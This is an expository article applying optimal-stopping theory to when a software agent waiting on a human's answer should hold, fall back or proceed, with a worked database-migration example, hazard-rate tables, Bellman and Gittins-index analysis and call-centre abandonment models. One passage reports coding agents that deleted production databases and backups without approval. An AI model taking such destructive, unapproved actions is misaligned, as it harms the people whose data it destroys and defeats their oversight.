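# Hold, fall back or proceed: optimal stopping while a request for help is unanswered

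## What does an agent have to decide while its question is unanswered?

A software agent is a program that carries out a task for someone over many steps, and it can often stop partway to ask a person a question. The person may be in a meeting, asleep or on leave. Until a reply comes, the agent can hold, fall back or proceed. Holding means keeping the question open and taking no consequential action. Falling back means ending the wait with a prepared low-risk action of modest value. Proceeding means ending the wait and doing what it asked about, on its own judgement. Choosing among these options is a problem in optimal stopping, the part of probability theory that deals with when to end a process whose future is random.

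Suppose an agent is moving a company's database to a new server. To finish, it has to delete a set of old records, and it has asked the engineer in charge for permission. Finishing the move is worth 100, in arbitrary units. A wrong deletion is worth −3000, and the action risk q, the chance that the deletion is wrong, is 5%. The fallback is to leave the records alone and deliver a partial result, worth 20. Each hour of waiting reduces the total value by 4.

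Proceeding without an answer has the expected value

P = 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 3000 = 95 − 150 = −55.

The deletion would go well nineteen times in twenty, and the twentieth case is bad enough to make the gamble a losing one. The engineer knows which records matter. With probability 0.95 she will say yes and the agent collects 100; otherwise she will say no and the agent falls back for 20. Acting on her answer is therefore worth

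A = 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 96.

An agent that stops waiting now gets its stop value M, the larger of F and P, which is 20 here. The answer gain Δ is the expected value with her answer minus M, or 96 − 20 = 76. All of this gain comes from cases where she says yes (0.95 × 80 = 76), because after a no the agent takes the fallback it would have taken anyway.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
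| Action risk | q | 5% |
| Proceed without an answer | P | −55 |
| Fall back | F | 20 |
| Stop value, the larger of F and P | M | 20 |
| Act on the answer | A | 96 |
| Answer gain, A − M | Δ | 76 |
| Delay cost | c | 4 per hour |

The figure of 96 is correct only if the engineer is always right. If she approved one in ten of the wrong deletions, A would drop to about 81 and the answer gain to about 61, which is still a lot to wait for.

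Agents have made deletions of this kind. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when a setup mistake on a new laptop led it to erase the live system instead of cleaning up duplicates, as Nolan reported in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (2026). The deletion removed 2.5 years of data, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), though Grigorev later recovered it with help from Amazon's cloud support. In April 2026 the founder of a company named PocketOS wrote that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted its production database and backups in nine seconds. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reprints the agent's response when the company challenged it, including the admission that it "should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution",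 which are roughly the options of holding and falling back. A model's account of its own error is weak evidence of what caused the error. The hosting company told reporters that this data was also recovered, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Neither agent was waiting for a reply, but the two cases illustrate how much damage an unapproved deletion can do. The −3000 in the example stands for a deletion that nobody can reverse.

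### Three options, and the price of holding

An agent that couldn't hold would take its 20 at once, even though the likely reply was a yes worth 100. An agent that could never proceed would lose nothing in this example, because proceeding is worth −55 and falling back is worth 20. But if the action risk were 1%, proceeding would be worth 99 − 30 = 69, and an agent that couldn't proceed would get 49 less each time it gave up on an answer. An agent without a fallback has to choose between a bad gamble and an open-ended wait for somebody who may never reply. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, from their experience with Electric Elves, an office assistant that at first could only wait or act.

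Holding is a decision too, because each hour of it lowers the agent's result, by 4 in the example. An answer after five hours leaves the agent with 96 − 20 = 76, and one after nineteen hours leaves it with 20, the same amount it could have had at the start. An answer after thirty hours leaves it at −24. If the engineer never replies and the agent never stops, the loss grows without limit.

After waiting nineteen hours, the agent has lost the 76 and can't recover any of it by falling back, so that loss is no reason to quit. It has the same options as at the start. It can take 20 now or lose 4 an hour for a chance at 96. Only the outlook for a reply may have changed. If that is as good as it was at the start, any reason the agent had to wait then still applies.

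The harm done by delay varies a good deal in practice. Nolan notes that some programmers let their agents check in less often, partly because it saves time; for them, the time lost to pauses evidently outweighed the protection. By contrast, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of deployed agents, found that 66% of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and that only 5 of its 20 case studies needed a response in real time. These figures measure how long users will wait for agents, not how long agents wait for people, but they suggest that an hour's delay would do little harm to many tasks, such as the batch jobs some companies run overnight, and would ruin a few, such as a phone call handled by a voice agent.

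### Reply times and reply rates

The agent does not know when the engineer will reply, but it may have a record of earlier questions. A probability distribution of reply times gives the chance of each possible delay, including the chance that no reply ever comes. Suppose the company has logged 100 such questions, and replies arrived over the first four hours as follows.

| Hour | Questions open at the start | Replies during the hour | Reply rate |
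|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 3 | 35 | 7 | 20% |
| 4 | 28 | 4 | 14% |

The last column shows the reply rate, which statisticians call the hazard rate. It is the chance per unit of time that an answer comes now, given that none has come yet. The 15 replies in the second hour are 15% of all the questions but 30% of the 50 still open after the first hour. An agent that has already waited an hour should use the 30% figure, because its question is among those 50. In continuous time, the reply rate is a function h(t), and a question still open at time t has a chance of about h(t) × dt of being answered in the next very short interval dt.

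The rate in the table falls because some questions never get a reply, which is common when people are the ones answering. Suppose this happens to 20 of the 100 questions. At the start, an open question has a 20% chance of being one of them. After four hours only 24 questions remain open, so the chance is 20 in 24, or 83%. Silence is therefore evidence that the message went astray or that the engineer does not intend to deal with it.

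Reply rates can also rise during the wait. An engineer in a two-hour meeting has a reply rate near zero until the meeting ends, and then a high one. An agent that can see her calendar should not give up ten minutes before the meeting ends.

Memoryless replies fall between these cases. The reply rate is constant, so the time already waited does not affect how much longer the agent should expect to wait. If the engineer has a 25% chance of answering in any given hour, regardless of earlier hours, the average wait is four hours. After ten silent hours, the average remaining wait is still four hours, just as a coin that has come up tails ten times is no more likely to come up heads. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) builds its model on this assumption. In its opening illustration, two coding agents have paused on questions to the same person, one about which time zone defines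 a business day and the other about whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The model gives the person the same chance of being available in every period, independently of the past, so the wait is memoryless when no other question is competing for that person's attention.

The assumption makes the mathematics easy, and it fits a person who checks on her agents at random moments. It fits less well when the agent doesn't know where the person is. Scerri and colleagues put the average reply time at five minutes for a user at a workstation and an hour for one carrying a handheld device. If both reply times are memoryless, the reply rates are 12 per hour and 1 per hour. An agent that thinks the two equally likely should at first expect a rate of 6.5 per hour, the average of the two. The chance of fifteen minutes of silence is only 5% for a user at a workstation, against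 78% for one with a handheld. After a quarter of an hour without a reply, the agent should therefore put the chance that the user is at a workstation at about 6% and expect a rate of about 1.7 per hour. The expected rate falls, even though each kind of user's rate is constant, because the silence makes it more likely that the user has a handheld.

### Choosing when to stop

A dice game shows how optimal stopping works. A player throws a die and may either take the number in dollars or throw once more and take the second number instead. The second throw is worth $3.50 on average, so she should keep a 4, 5 or 6 and throw again on a 1, 2 or 3. With this strategy, the game is worth $4.25 on average. In general, the player works out what continuing is worth, assuming she chooses well from then on, and stops whenever the sum in hand is at least as large.

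If the agent stops, it gets the stop value of 20. If it continues, it gives up a little value for more time in which the answer may come, and it faces the same choice again if the answer hasn't come. A stopping rule may use only what the agent has observed so far. "Fall back at noon" and "fall back once the engineer's calendar shows that she has left for the day" both meet this requirement. "Fall back at once if she is never going to reply" would be a better rule than either, but the agent can't follow it because it can't know in advance whether she will reply.

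The player in the game stops to keep a good throw. The agent doesn't have to decide whether to stop when the answer arrives, because the answer itself ends the wait, so its stopping rule only covers how long to wait without one.

### Where the clock came from

Early work on agents that consult their users compared acting with asking and rarely covered what happens after the agent asks. The standard statement is Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar. Each option has one value if the user wants to schedule a meeting and another if not. The option's expected utility is the average of the two values, weighted by p and 1 − p, and the program takes the option with the highest expected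 utility. Plotted against p, the three expected utilities are straight lines, which typically cross to give two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

The same comparison works for the database. Let p be the chance that the deletion is right, and suppose for the moment that asking a question loses 8 because it interrupts the engineer. Proceeding is worth 100p − 3000(1 − p), falling back is worth 20, and asking is worth 100p + 20(1 − p) − 8. Asking beats falling back once p is above 10%, and proceeding beats asking only above 99.7%, so at p = 95% the agent should ask. But the comparison gives asking a single fixed value, as if the reply were immediate, so it doesn't help an agent that asked three hours ago and is still waiting. By then the engineer has already been interrupted, and the 8 drops out of every later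 choice. The off-switch game, a more recent model of a robot that may act, shut down or defer to a human, doesn't include late replies either.

Horvitz knew that users ignore questions. LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want the service, and waited longer if it heard a "hmmm". If no answer came, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Although the working program adjusted its timeout in this way, the published formula for choosing among the three options had no term for the delay.

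Research on adjustable autonomy, the study of agents that hand decisions to people and take them back, introduced that term. Scerri and colleagues objected in 2002 that earlier methods committed the agent permanently to either acting or transferring control and waiting, and ignored how the delay affected everyone else. Their model includes a probability distribution over the time of the reply and a penalty that grows with the wait, and it does not assume that the person will answer or has even seen the question. An agent in this model can follow a plan such as "ask the user, wait up to five minutes, then decide alone", and can compute the plan's expected value by weighting each possible reply time by its probability. It can also accept a penalty to postpone the deadline, for instance by moving a meeting back fifteen minutes to give the person more time to reply.

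Recent work on language-model agents also uses optimal stopping, though often for the earlier decision of when to ask for help. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent updates its belief about whether it is on the right track as it works, and at each step either continues, for a small penalty, or escalates to a more capable helper. Escalating carries a fixed penalty plus the expected loss if the help turns out to be wrong. The formula doesn't include reply time, so it determines when the agent should ask but not how long it should then wait.

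## How is the wait written as an optimal stopping problem?

The model begins once the agent has sent its question. The agent's state, x, is everything it can observe that bears on the rest of the wait. In the database example, the state might include how long the question has been open, what the engineer's calendar shows and whether the old server is still running properly. The state must contain enough information that also knowing the earlier history wouldn't change the agent's forecast.

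While the agent holds, a reply comes at the rate h(x) and ends the wait with the answer value A. Each hour of holding subtracts the delay cost c. Harm can also occur during the wait, for example if the old server fails with half of the data still on it. The model gives harm a rate λ and an outcome of −D, which ends the task. If the agent stops, it gets the stop value M, the larger of F and P. Any of these quantities may depend on the state, but none includes the cost of hours already spent.

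### Stopping now or an instant later

Compare stopping now with holding for a very short time dt and then stopping. During that time a reply comes with probability h dt and harm with probability λ dt, and the chance of both is small enough to ignore. If neither happens, the agent stops after all, but its stop value may have moved a little, to M + M′ dt, where M′ is the rate at which the stop value is changing. Holding for that short time is therefore worth

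h dt × A − λ dt × D + (1 − h dt − λ dt)(M + M′ dt) − c dt.

Subtracting M, dropping the terms in dt² and dividing by dt leaves the net gain rate of holding:

g = h(A − M) − c − λ(M + D) + M′.

The agent should hold while g is positive, which is to say while

h(A − M) > c + λ(M + D) − M′.

The left side, the reply rate times the answer gain, is the expected gain per hour of waiting. On the right, c is the ordinary loss from an hour's delay. The harm term multiplies λ by M + D because harm leaves the agent with −D and without the M it could have taken a moment earlier. The last term accounts for changes in the stop value M. Holding is less worthwhile when a partial result is losing value (M′ is negative) and more worthwhile when it is gaining value. This change is separate from c, which is subtracted whether the agent ends up with M or with A. A change in A doesn't appear because over an instant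 it matters only if the answer arrives in that instant.

If delay is the only loss from waiting, the rule reduces to h > c/Δ, and the cut-off reply rate is 4/76 = 0.053 per hour. If replies are memoryless, that rate corresponds to a mean wait of 19 hours. If the old server also has a 1% chance per hour of failing, with an outcome of −100, the harm term adds 0.01 × (20 + 100) = 1.2 to the hourly loss from waiting, and the cut-off rises to 5.2/76 = 0.068 per hour.

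| What holding costs | Price per hour | Cut-off reply rate | Mean wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay only | 4 | 0.053 | 19.0 hours |
| Delay, and harm at λ = 0.01 with D = 100 | 5.2 | 0.068 | 14.6 hours |
| Delay, and a fallback losing 1 an hour | 5 | 0.066 | 15.2 hours |
| All of these | 6.2 | 0.082 | 12.3 hours |

Even a 1% risk of harm shortens the longest mean wait the agent can accept by more than four hours. If D were 3000 instead of 100, the same risk would put the cut-off at 0.45, and the agent could justify waiting only for someone who answers within a couple of hours on average.

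Ross (1969), in *Infinitesimal Look-Ahead Stopping Rules*, worked out the general form of this comparison for continuous-time processes. For each state, he took the rate at which the reward for stopping is expected to change and subtracted the running cost. The one-instant rule stops in the first state where the difference is zero or less.

### Looking further ahead

The one-instant rule assumes that an agent that holds will stop immediately afterwards. A real agent can hold again. To take account of this, divide time into steps, and let h and λ stand for the chances of a reply and of harm within one step, with c the cost of a step. Write Vₙ(x) for the value of being in state x at step n with the question still open, if the agent chooses well from then on. Then

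Vₙ(x) = max { M(x), −c + hA − λD + (1 − h − λ) E[Vₙ₊₁(y)] },

where y is the state one step later. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a decision now in terms of the value of the decisions that follow it. The one-instant comparison has the same form with M in place of Vₙ₊₁.

If there is a last step N by which the agent has to stop, it can solve the equation by backward induction:

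1. For every state at step N, set the value equal to M(x), since the agent has to stop there.
2. Move back one step. For every state, work out the value of holding from the formula, using the values found for the step after it.
3. Compare the result with M(x). Write down the larger number as the value of that state, and note whether it came from stopping or from holding.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until you reach the present.
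5. While the question is open, look up the current state at each step and do what the table has for it.

Suppose that after her two-hour meeting the engineer spends an hour at her desk, with a 50% chance of replying in that time, and then leaves for a long holiday. There is no risk of harm, and each hour of waiting counts in full against the agent. Backward induction starts from the bottom of this table.

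| Start of hour | Chance of a reply during it | Stop | Hold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | −4 + 50 = 46 | Hold |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | −4 + 54 = 50 | Hold |
| 3 | 50% | 20 | −4 + 48 + 10 = 54 | Hold |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | −4 + 20 = 16 | Stop |

The agent should hold through the meeting and fall back when she leaves. An agent that looked only one hour ahead would have stopped at the start, because holding for the first hour loses 4 and can't bring an answer. The lecture notes *Optimal stopping* give a formula that shows the mistake. The advantage of holding over stopping equals the gain from one more step plus the expected advantage of holding after that step, with negative advantages counted as zero. At the start of hour 1, the one-step gain is −4 and the later advantage, which the one-step rule leaves out, is 50 − 20 = 30, so holding is ahead by 26.

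Backward induction takes little computation here because the agent learns only that no reply has come, which leaves one state per step. A month of hourly steps needs about 720 comparisons. It takes much more computation when the agent has a lot to observe. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's textbook on optimal stopping, gives the example of a problem with 20 steps and ten possible observations at each, which has too many possible histories for a computer to list. A compact state, such as "hours waited, and whether she is at her desk", avoids most of that work.

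### When one instant is enough

If the one-instant comparison favours holding, the agent should hold, because holding for one instant already beats stopping and the best plan must be at least as good. The comparison is wrong only when it favours stopping but a longer wait would have been better.

Chow and Robbins (1961), in *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, described a class of problems without such mistakes, which they called the monotone case. In a monotone problem, once stopping looks at least as good as taking one more step, it will look at least as good at every later step, whatever the agent observes. Their example is a person who pays for each of a series of random draws and keeps the best. For instance, each throw of a die might cost 50 cents, with the highest throw so far as the prize in dollars. A player whose best throw is a 3 should throw again, because another throw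 raises her prize by a dollar on average. If her best throw is a 4, the average gain is exactly 50 cents, so she may as well stop. Her best throw can never go down, so the case for stopping can't weaken later, and she only needs to look one throw ahead. If she stops at 4 or higher, she needs two throws on average and ends with an average of 5, which leaves her $4 after paying. Chow and Robbins showed that when each draw has the same cost, the expected net payoff equals the stopping threshold, which is 4 in this game.

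Backward induction explains why the one-step comparison works in the monotone case. Just before the last step, only one step remains, so the comparison is exact. If the comparison favors stopping one step earlier, then in a monotone problem the agent will also stop at the following step. The value of that following step is therefore the stop value, which is the value the one-step comparison uses. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the present.

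For the continuous-time version, Ross used an identity that also applies to the waiting agent. The expected value of any stopping rule equals the value of stopping now plus the expected total of the net gain rate g over the time the agent holds. The agent should therefore hold while g is positive, and stop when g reaches zero if g never becomes positive again. Ross stated this condition in terms of states: once the process enters the set of states where g is zero or negative, it must never leave.

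Ferguson's chapter also contains a problem close to the agent's. A person fishes in a lake with a known number of fish, each fish is worth 1, and time costs c per hour. With one fish, this is the same as waiting for one answer with an answer gain of 1, and the one-instant rule is to keep fishing while the hazard rate of the catch is above c. Ferguson shows that this rule is optimal if the hazard rate only falls. The rule can fail if the hazard rate rises. In the company's log of reply times the hazard rate only fell, so its agents could use the rule safely.

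If the wait has no last step, the one-step rule needs one more condition to be optimal. In another of Ferguson's examples, a player owes slightly less than a dollar and can either pay or toss a coin that cancels the debt or roughly doubles it. At every stage, paying now is a little better than tossing once more and then paying, so the problem is monotone and the one-step rule has her pay at once. Yet if she keeps tossing, the coin is certain to cancel the debt eventually, and she pays nothing. This depends on the debt being able to grow without limit. It can't happen in the agent's problem as long as A, M and D stay within fixed bounds and the delay cost only accumulates, a condition Ferguson proves sufficient.

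### When it fails

Suppose the engineer always replies within 30 hours and is equally likely to do so at any moment in that period. At the start, the reply rate is 1/30, or 0.033 per hour. That is below the cut-off of 0.053, so under the one-instant rule the agent falls back at once and gets 20. If it waited for the answer, it would on average wait 15 hours, lose 60 to the delay, and end up with 96 − 60 = 36.

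The reply rate in this example rises with time. After t hours of silence, the reply must come in the remaining 30 − t hours, so the rate is 1/(30 − t). It passes the cut-off after 11 hours. Weighted by the chance that the question is still open, the net gain rate adds up to a loss of about 8 over the first 11 hours and a gain of about 24 over the remaining 19. An agent that looks only one instant ahead counts the start of the loss but not the later gain.

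Holding for 11 hours and then giving up would be worse still, because the agent would take the whole loss and none of the gain. Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2000), in *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues*, found the same problem for telephone callers who can't tell how long the queue is. They differentiated the expected utility of hanging up after a time T. The derivative is zero where the hazard rate equals the caller's cost–benefit ratio, which corresponds to c/Δ, but if the hazard rate is rising there, the point is a minimum. Scerri and colleagues suggest finding the best time to transfer control by setting the derivative of the expected utility to zero. With uniform replies, that method gives 11 hours, the worst timeout available. An agent that uses it also has to check the value of stopping at once and of waiting to the end.

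When the stop value changes over time, the one-instant rule can give the wrong answer even if the reply rate is constant. Suppose replies are memoryless and arrive at a rate of 0.06 per hour, and the fallback loses 1 an hour until it is worth nothing. The reply rate is below the cut-off of 0.066 given for this case in the table above, so the rule has the agent stop and take 20. But a reply takes 16.7 hours on average, and waiting that long reduces the payoff by 67. Acting on the reply is worth at least 95 even if the fallback has become worthless by then, so waiting for it is worth at least 28, which is more than 20. The rule goes wrong because it counts the fallback's decline as a loss, even though the agent is unlikely to need the fallback.

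### A test for any distribution of replies

Backward induction would deal with all of these cases. If c, A and M are constant and the agent learns nothing during the wait except that no reply has come, there is a shorter method. Let T be the further time until the reply, counted from now and infinite if no reply ever comes. The agent should hold if there is some further wait u for which

P(T ≤ u) / E[min(T, u)] > c/Δ.

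The numerator is the chance of a reply within u. The denominator is the time the agent expects to spend waiting if it gives up at u, since it waits for T or for u, whichever is shorter. An unlimited wait counts as one of the possible values of u. The proof takes two lines:

- Holding for at most u and then stopping is worth M + Δ × P(T ≤ u) − c × E[min(T, u)], which exceeds M exactly when the inequality holds.
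- An agent that observes only silence has nothing to choose except u, so if no u passes the test, no policy is worth more than M.

The table applies the test to uniform replies.

| Give up after | Chance of a reply | Expected hours of waiting | Ratio | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 17% | 4.6 | 0.036 | 14.3 |
| 11 hours | 37% | 9.0 | 0.041 | 11.9 |
| 22 hours | 73% | 13.9 | 0.053 | 20.0 |
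| 30 hours | 100% | 15.0 | 0.067 | 36.0 |

Any limit beyond 22 hours passes the test, so the agent should hold. As u shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches the current reply rate, so the one-instant rule tests only the smallest value of u. The test shows whether to hold now. To decide how long to keep holding, the agent has to repeat the test as the silence lengthens or compare the values in the last column.

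An agent with a log of past questions can estimate the ratio by counting. In the company's log, 76 of the 100 questions received a reply within four hours. At the start of each hour, 100, 50, 35 and 28 questions were still open, which adds up to 213 hours of waiting if each question counts as open for the whole hour in which its reply came. The ratio is 76/213, or 0.36 replies per hour waited, nearly seven times the cut-off. If the agent has a formula for the distribution instead of a log, the expected waiting time is the area, from now until u, under the curve that gives the chance that the question is still open. *Optimal Multiserver Scheduling with Unknown Job Sizes in Heavy Traffic* (2020) uses this form for the time a computer spends on a job.

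The test can include a constant risk of harm with two changes. The term c becomes c + λ(M + D), and the agent counts only replies that come before any harm and stops counting waiting time if harm occurs.

### The Gittins index

The same ratio occurs in scheduling theory. Suppose a computer has several jobs of unknown length and can switch between them freely. The Gittins policy minimizes the average time from a job's arrival to its completion by always running the job with the highest Gittins index. For a job that has already run for some time, *SEH* (2021) divides the chance that it finishes within a further stretch of service by the expected length of service in that stretch. The index is the largest value of this ratio over all possible stretches. If "completion" is replaced with "reply" and "service" with "waiting", the index is the left side of the agent's test at the best choice of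 u. The agent should hold whenever the Gittins index of its question is above c/Δ.

*Optimal Scheduling and Exact Response Time Analysis for Multistage Jobs* (Scully, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf, 2018) defines the Gittins index through a problem that matches the agent's even more closely. A single job brings a reward r if it finishes, running it costs 1 per unit of time, and the operator may give up at any moment. The Gittins index is 1 divided by the smallest reward that makes the job worth running. For the agent, dividing the answer gain of 76 by the delay cost of 4 per hour gives a reward of 19. With uniform reply times the smallest worthwhile reward is 15, so the agent holds. It would stop at once if the answer gain were below 15 × 4 = 60.

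The inverse of the ratio is the hours of waiting per reply, which may be the easiest form to use. *Performance of the Gittins Policy in the G/G/1 and G/G/k* (2023) ranks jobs by this inverse, the expected service time per completion under the best choice of when to give up. In the example, waiting is worthwhile for the agent at up to 19 hours per reply, and the uniform distribution gives 15 hours per reply.

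The index of a job depends only on how long that job has run, yet it determines the best order for the whole queue, a result that *Scheduling jobs with unknown size distribution in a M/G/1 queue* (2026) calls "very strong". An agent with a single question can therefore compute the index in advance for each possible length of silence. The index compares an uncertain option with a sure one of equal value, as Scully and Terenin (2025) explain in *The Gittins Index*. With A fixed at 96, waiting for a uniform reply is equivalent to a sure 36, so the agent should wait if its stop value is below 36 and stop if it is above.

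Their main example shows how the index can correct a one-step rule. A player has 10 in hand and may open two boxes at a cost of 1 each, keeping only the best prize. One box contains 14 with probability 1/2, the other contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If she looks only one step ahead, she opens the box with the 14 first, because it adds 1 on average against 0.6 for the other. Even if she plays optimally after that, she averages 11.3. She averages 11.4 if she opens the box with the 18 first, because she can still try the safer box after a miss. The Gittins index is 12 for the box with the 14 and 13 for the box with the 18, so it correctly puts the box with the 18 first.

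The scheduling literature makes it easy to overlook that the short test considers only plans of the form "wait until u". If the agent expects to learn something useful during the wait, those plans are not enough and it needs the Bellman equation. Suppose that in an hour the engineer's calendar will show whether she is working today. There is a 20% chance that she is, in which case she will reply exactly ten hours from now. Otherwise she won't reply at all. Waiting ten hours regardless gains an expected 0.2 × 76, or about 15, and loses 40 to the delay, and no other fixed wait does better than stopping now. But the agent can hold for one hour, which loses 4, and continue only if she is in. The remaining nine hours would then lose 36 for a certain gain of 76, a net gain of 40. This plan is worth 20 − 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 24, compared with 20 for stopping now, so the agent should hold even though every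 fixed wait fails the test. In a statistical example from Ferguson, stopping at once beats every plan with a fixed stopping time, but it is better still to take one observation and then decide whether to go on to the 41st.

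## When should the agent fall back at once, and when should it wait indefinitely?

If the agent observes only silence while it waits, its only choice is how many hours, u, to wait before falling back. Falling back at once means u = 0, and waiting indefinitely means setting no limit. When the delay cost, the answer value and the stop value are constant, and the reply rate is constant or rising, one of these two extremes is at least as good as any deadline between them.

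### Why no deadline in between does better

Write S(u) for the chance that the question is still open after u hours. Moving the deadline slightly later makes a difference only if the question is still open at u. In that case the agent gains Δ at the reply rate and loses c, so the value V of the plan changes with the deadline at the rate

V′(u) = S(u) × (h(u)Δ − c).

S(u) is never negative, so a later deadline adds value while the reply rate is above the cut-off c/Δ and loses value while it is below. A reply rate that never falls can cross the cut-off only once, from below. If the rate starts above the cut-off, it stays there, and the agent should wait until the answer comes. If the rate never reaches the cut-off, the agent should fall back at once. If the rate starts below and crosses later, the plan's value first falls and then rises as the deadline moves later, so it is highest at one end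 or the other, and the agent has to compare falling back at once with waiting indefinitely.

That comparison depends only on the average reply time. Waiting for a reply that is certain to come is worth A minus c times the mean wait, which exceeds M if the mean wait is under Δ/c, or 19 hours in the database example. The same test is also correct in the other two cases, because a reply rate always above 1/19 per hour means an average wait of less than 19 hours, and a rate always below it means a longer one.

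A traveller at a bus stop has a similar problem. In *Walk versus Wait*, Chen, Kominers and Sinnott (2008) asked how long he should wait for a bus before he starts walking. They solved for the waiting limit that makes the expected travel time equal to the time the walk would take. In *A Note on Walking Versus Waiting*, Morton (2008) minimized the expected travel time instead, and found that if the bus's hazard rate is rising, the best limit is either zero or infinite. For the engineer who always replies within 30 hours, the first method gives a limit of 22 hours, which is only as good as falling back at once. Waiting without a limit is better.

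In Morton's main example, a bus runs at regular intervals and the traveller knows the interval but not the timetable, so every arrival time within the interval is equally likely. The table applies his cases to the engineer.

| She always replies within | Mean wait | Value of waiting for her | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | 7.5 hours | 66 | Wait; the reply rate is above the cut-off from the start |
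| 30 hours | 15 hours | 36 | Wait, although the reply rate starts below the cut-off |
| 38 hours | 19 hours | 20 | Either |
| 50 hours | 25 hours | −4 | Fall back at once |

In the 38-hour case, falling back at once and waiting indefinitely are equally good, but Morton points out that someone who has decided to wait should not then give up. If the engineer has not replied after 19 hours, the reply will come within the next 19, after 9.5 more hours on average, so the rest of the wait is worth 96 − 38 = 58.

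An agent that reconsiders every minute will reach the same decision as one that plans at the start. Mandelbaum and Shimkin note that this is also true of their callers, as long as the costs do not change during the wait and the caller correctly updates her expectations as she waits.

### Memoryless replies

With memoryless replies the reply rate never crosses the cut-off at all. If the mean wait is m hours, holding for at most u hours is worth

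V(u) = M + (Δ − cm) × (1 − e^(−u/m)).

The last factor is the chance that the reply comes within u hours. This chance grows with u, so a longer limit is always better if Δ is larger than cm and always worse if Δ is smaller.

| Give up after | Mean reply time 10 hours | Mean reply time 19 hours | Mean reply time 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 hours | 34 | 20 | 13 |
| 10 hours | 43 | 20 | 8 |
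| 20 hours | 51 | 20 | −1 |
| No limit | 56 | 20 | −24 |

If the engineer takes ten hours on average to answer, waiting for her is worth 96 − 40 = 56, and the agent should wait until she does. If she takes 30 hours on average, waiting is worth 96 − 120 = −24, and the agent should fall back at once, which is worth 20. Waiting five hours and then falling back is worse than the best choice in both cases, by 22 in the first and 7 in the second. If she takes 19 hours on average, the limit makes no difference, because waiting is worth 96 − 76 = 20, the same as falling back.

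The 56 is an average over waits of very different lengths. When the mean wait is ten hours, the engineer takes more than 19 hours to reply in about 15% of cases, and the agent then ends up with less than the 20 it could have had at the start. Giving up at hour 19 would still have been a mistake given what the agent knew then, because the remaining wait still averaged ten hours. A user who cares more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about the average may still prefer a limit on the wait, but the model maximizes expected value and doesn't include that preference.

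### Callers in a queue they cannot see

Mandelbaum and Shimkin developed their model to explain how long people stay on the line when they telephone a call centre. A caller gains r if an operator answers and loses c for each unit of time she waits. She also has a probability distribution for W, the time an operator would take to reach her if she never hung up. If she decides to hang up at time T, her expected utility is

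U(T) = E[r × 1{W ≤ T} − c × min(W, T)],

where 1{W ≤ T} equals 1 if an operator reaches her by time T and 0 otherwise. Differentiating with respect to T gives

U′(T) = r × S(T) × (H(T) − c/r),

where S(T) is the chance that she is still waiting at T and H(T) is the hazard rate of being answered. Hanging up is worth nothing in this model, so r is the whole gain from an answer and corresponds to Δ. The formula is then the same as the one for the agent's deadline.

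Part (i) of their Proposition 2 follows from it. If the hazard rate never falls, the caller should either hang up immediately or never hang up. The better choice depends on her cost–benefit ratio c/r and how long she expects to wait.

Theorem 7 extends the result from one caller to a whole call centre. Calls arrive at random, several operators take them in order, and call lengths are memoryless. Callers differ in their cost–benefit ratios, and their expectations match the waits that actually occur. Mandelbaum and Shimkin prove that such a system has exactly one equilibrium. Callers whose ratio is above a threshold hang up at once if no operator is free, and the others stay until somebody answers. The proof depends on the fact that the hazard rate in this kind of queue never falls, whatever pattern of hang-ups the callers adopt, so no caller can gain by leaving partway. In the equilibrium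 the hazard rate is constant and equal to the threshold, so the callers who stay have a memoryless wait.

Customers behave in much the same way in an older model by Naor, in which they can see the queue. According to Sherzer and Kerner (2017), in *Customers' abandonment strategy in an M/G/1 queue*, Naor's customers join if the queue is short enough and then stay until they are served. Sherzer and Kerner call the solution trivial for any service time with a rising hazard rate, because a customer who joins never leaves before being served.

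Real callers do not all either hang up at once or wait indefinitely. Mandelbaum and Shimkin cite AT&T studies in which 44% of callers hung up when an operator took 15 seconds to respond, and 69% when the operator took 30 seconds. If callers left at once or never, the two figures would be about the same. Mandelbaum and Shimkin consider the result "quite unsatisfactory" as a description of callers. They attribute the mismatch to the assumptions, and suggest that callers become more impatient as they wait and lose confidence that anyone will answer.

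The second of these explanations applies to both people and software, but the first applies less to software. Mandelbaum and Shimkin divide the cost of waiting into the value of the caller's time, which grows roughly in proportion to the wait, and impatience, which grows faster. An agent doesn't feel impatience unless its designers add a cost that imitates it, so a constant c may suit an agent better than a person.

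Other models change the costs or rewards. Shimkin and Mandelbaum (2004), in *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues*, later allowed the waiting cost to be nonlinear. In an earlier model by Hassin and Haviv that Sherzer and Kerner describe, the service is worth nothing after a fixed time, and customers who join wait until exactly that time. Their hazard rate still rises, and they leave only because the reward expires.

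### Leaving the decision with the user

Scerri and colleagues reached a similar result for agents that hand a decision to a person and may later take it back. Their Lemma 1 compares two plans that are identical except that one ends with the agent making the decision itself. The plan with that final step is better if, at some time before waiting costs stop growing, the expected cost of leaving the decision with the user exceeds the difference in quality between the user's decision and the agent's. The expected cost should be calculated from the reply probabilities given the silence so far, but the lemma's printed formula omits this update.

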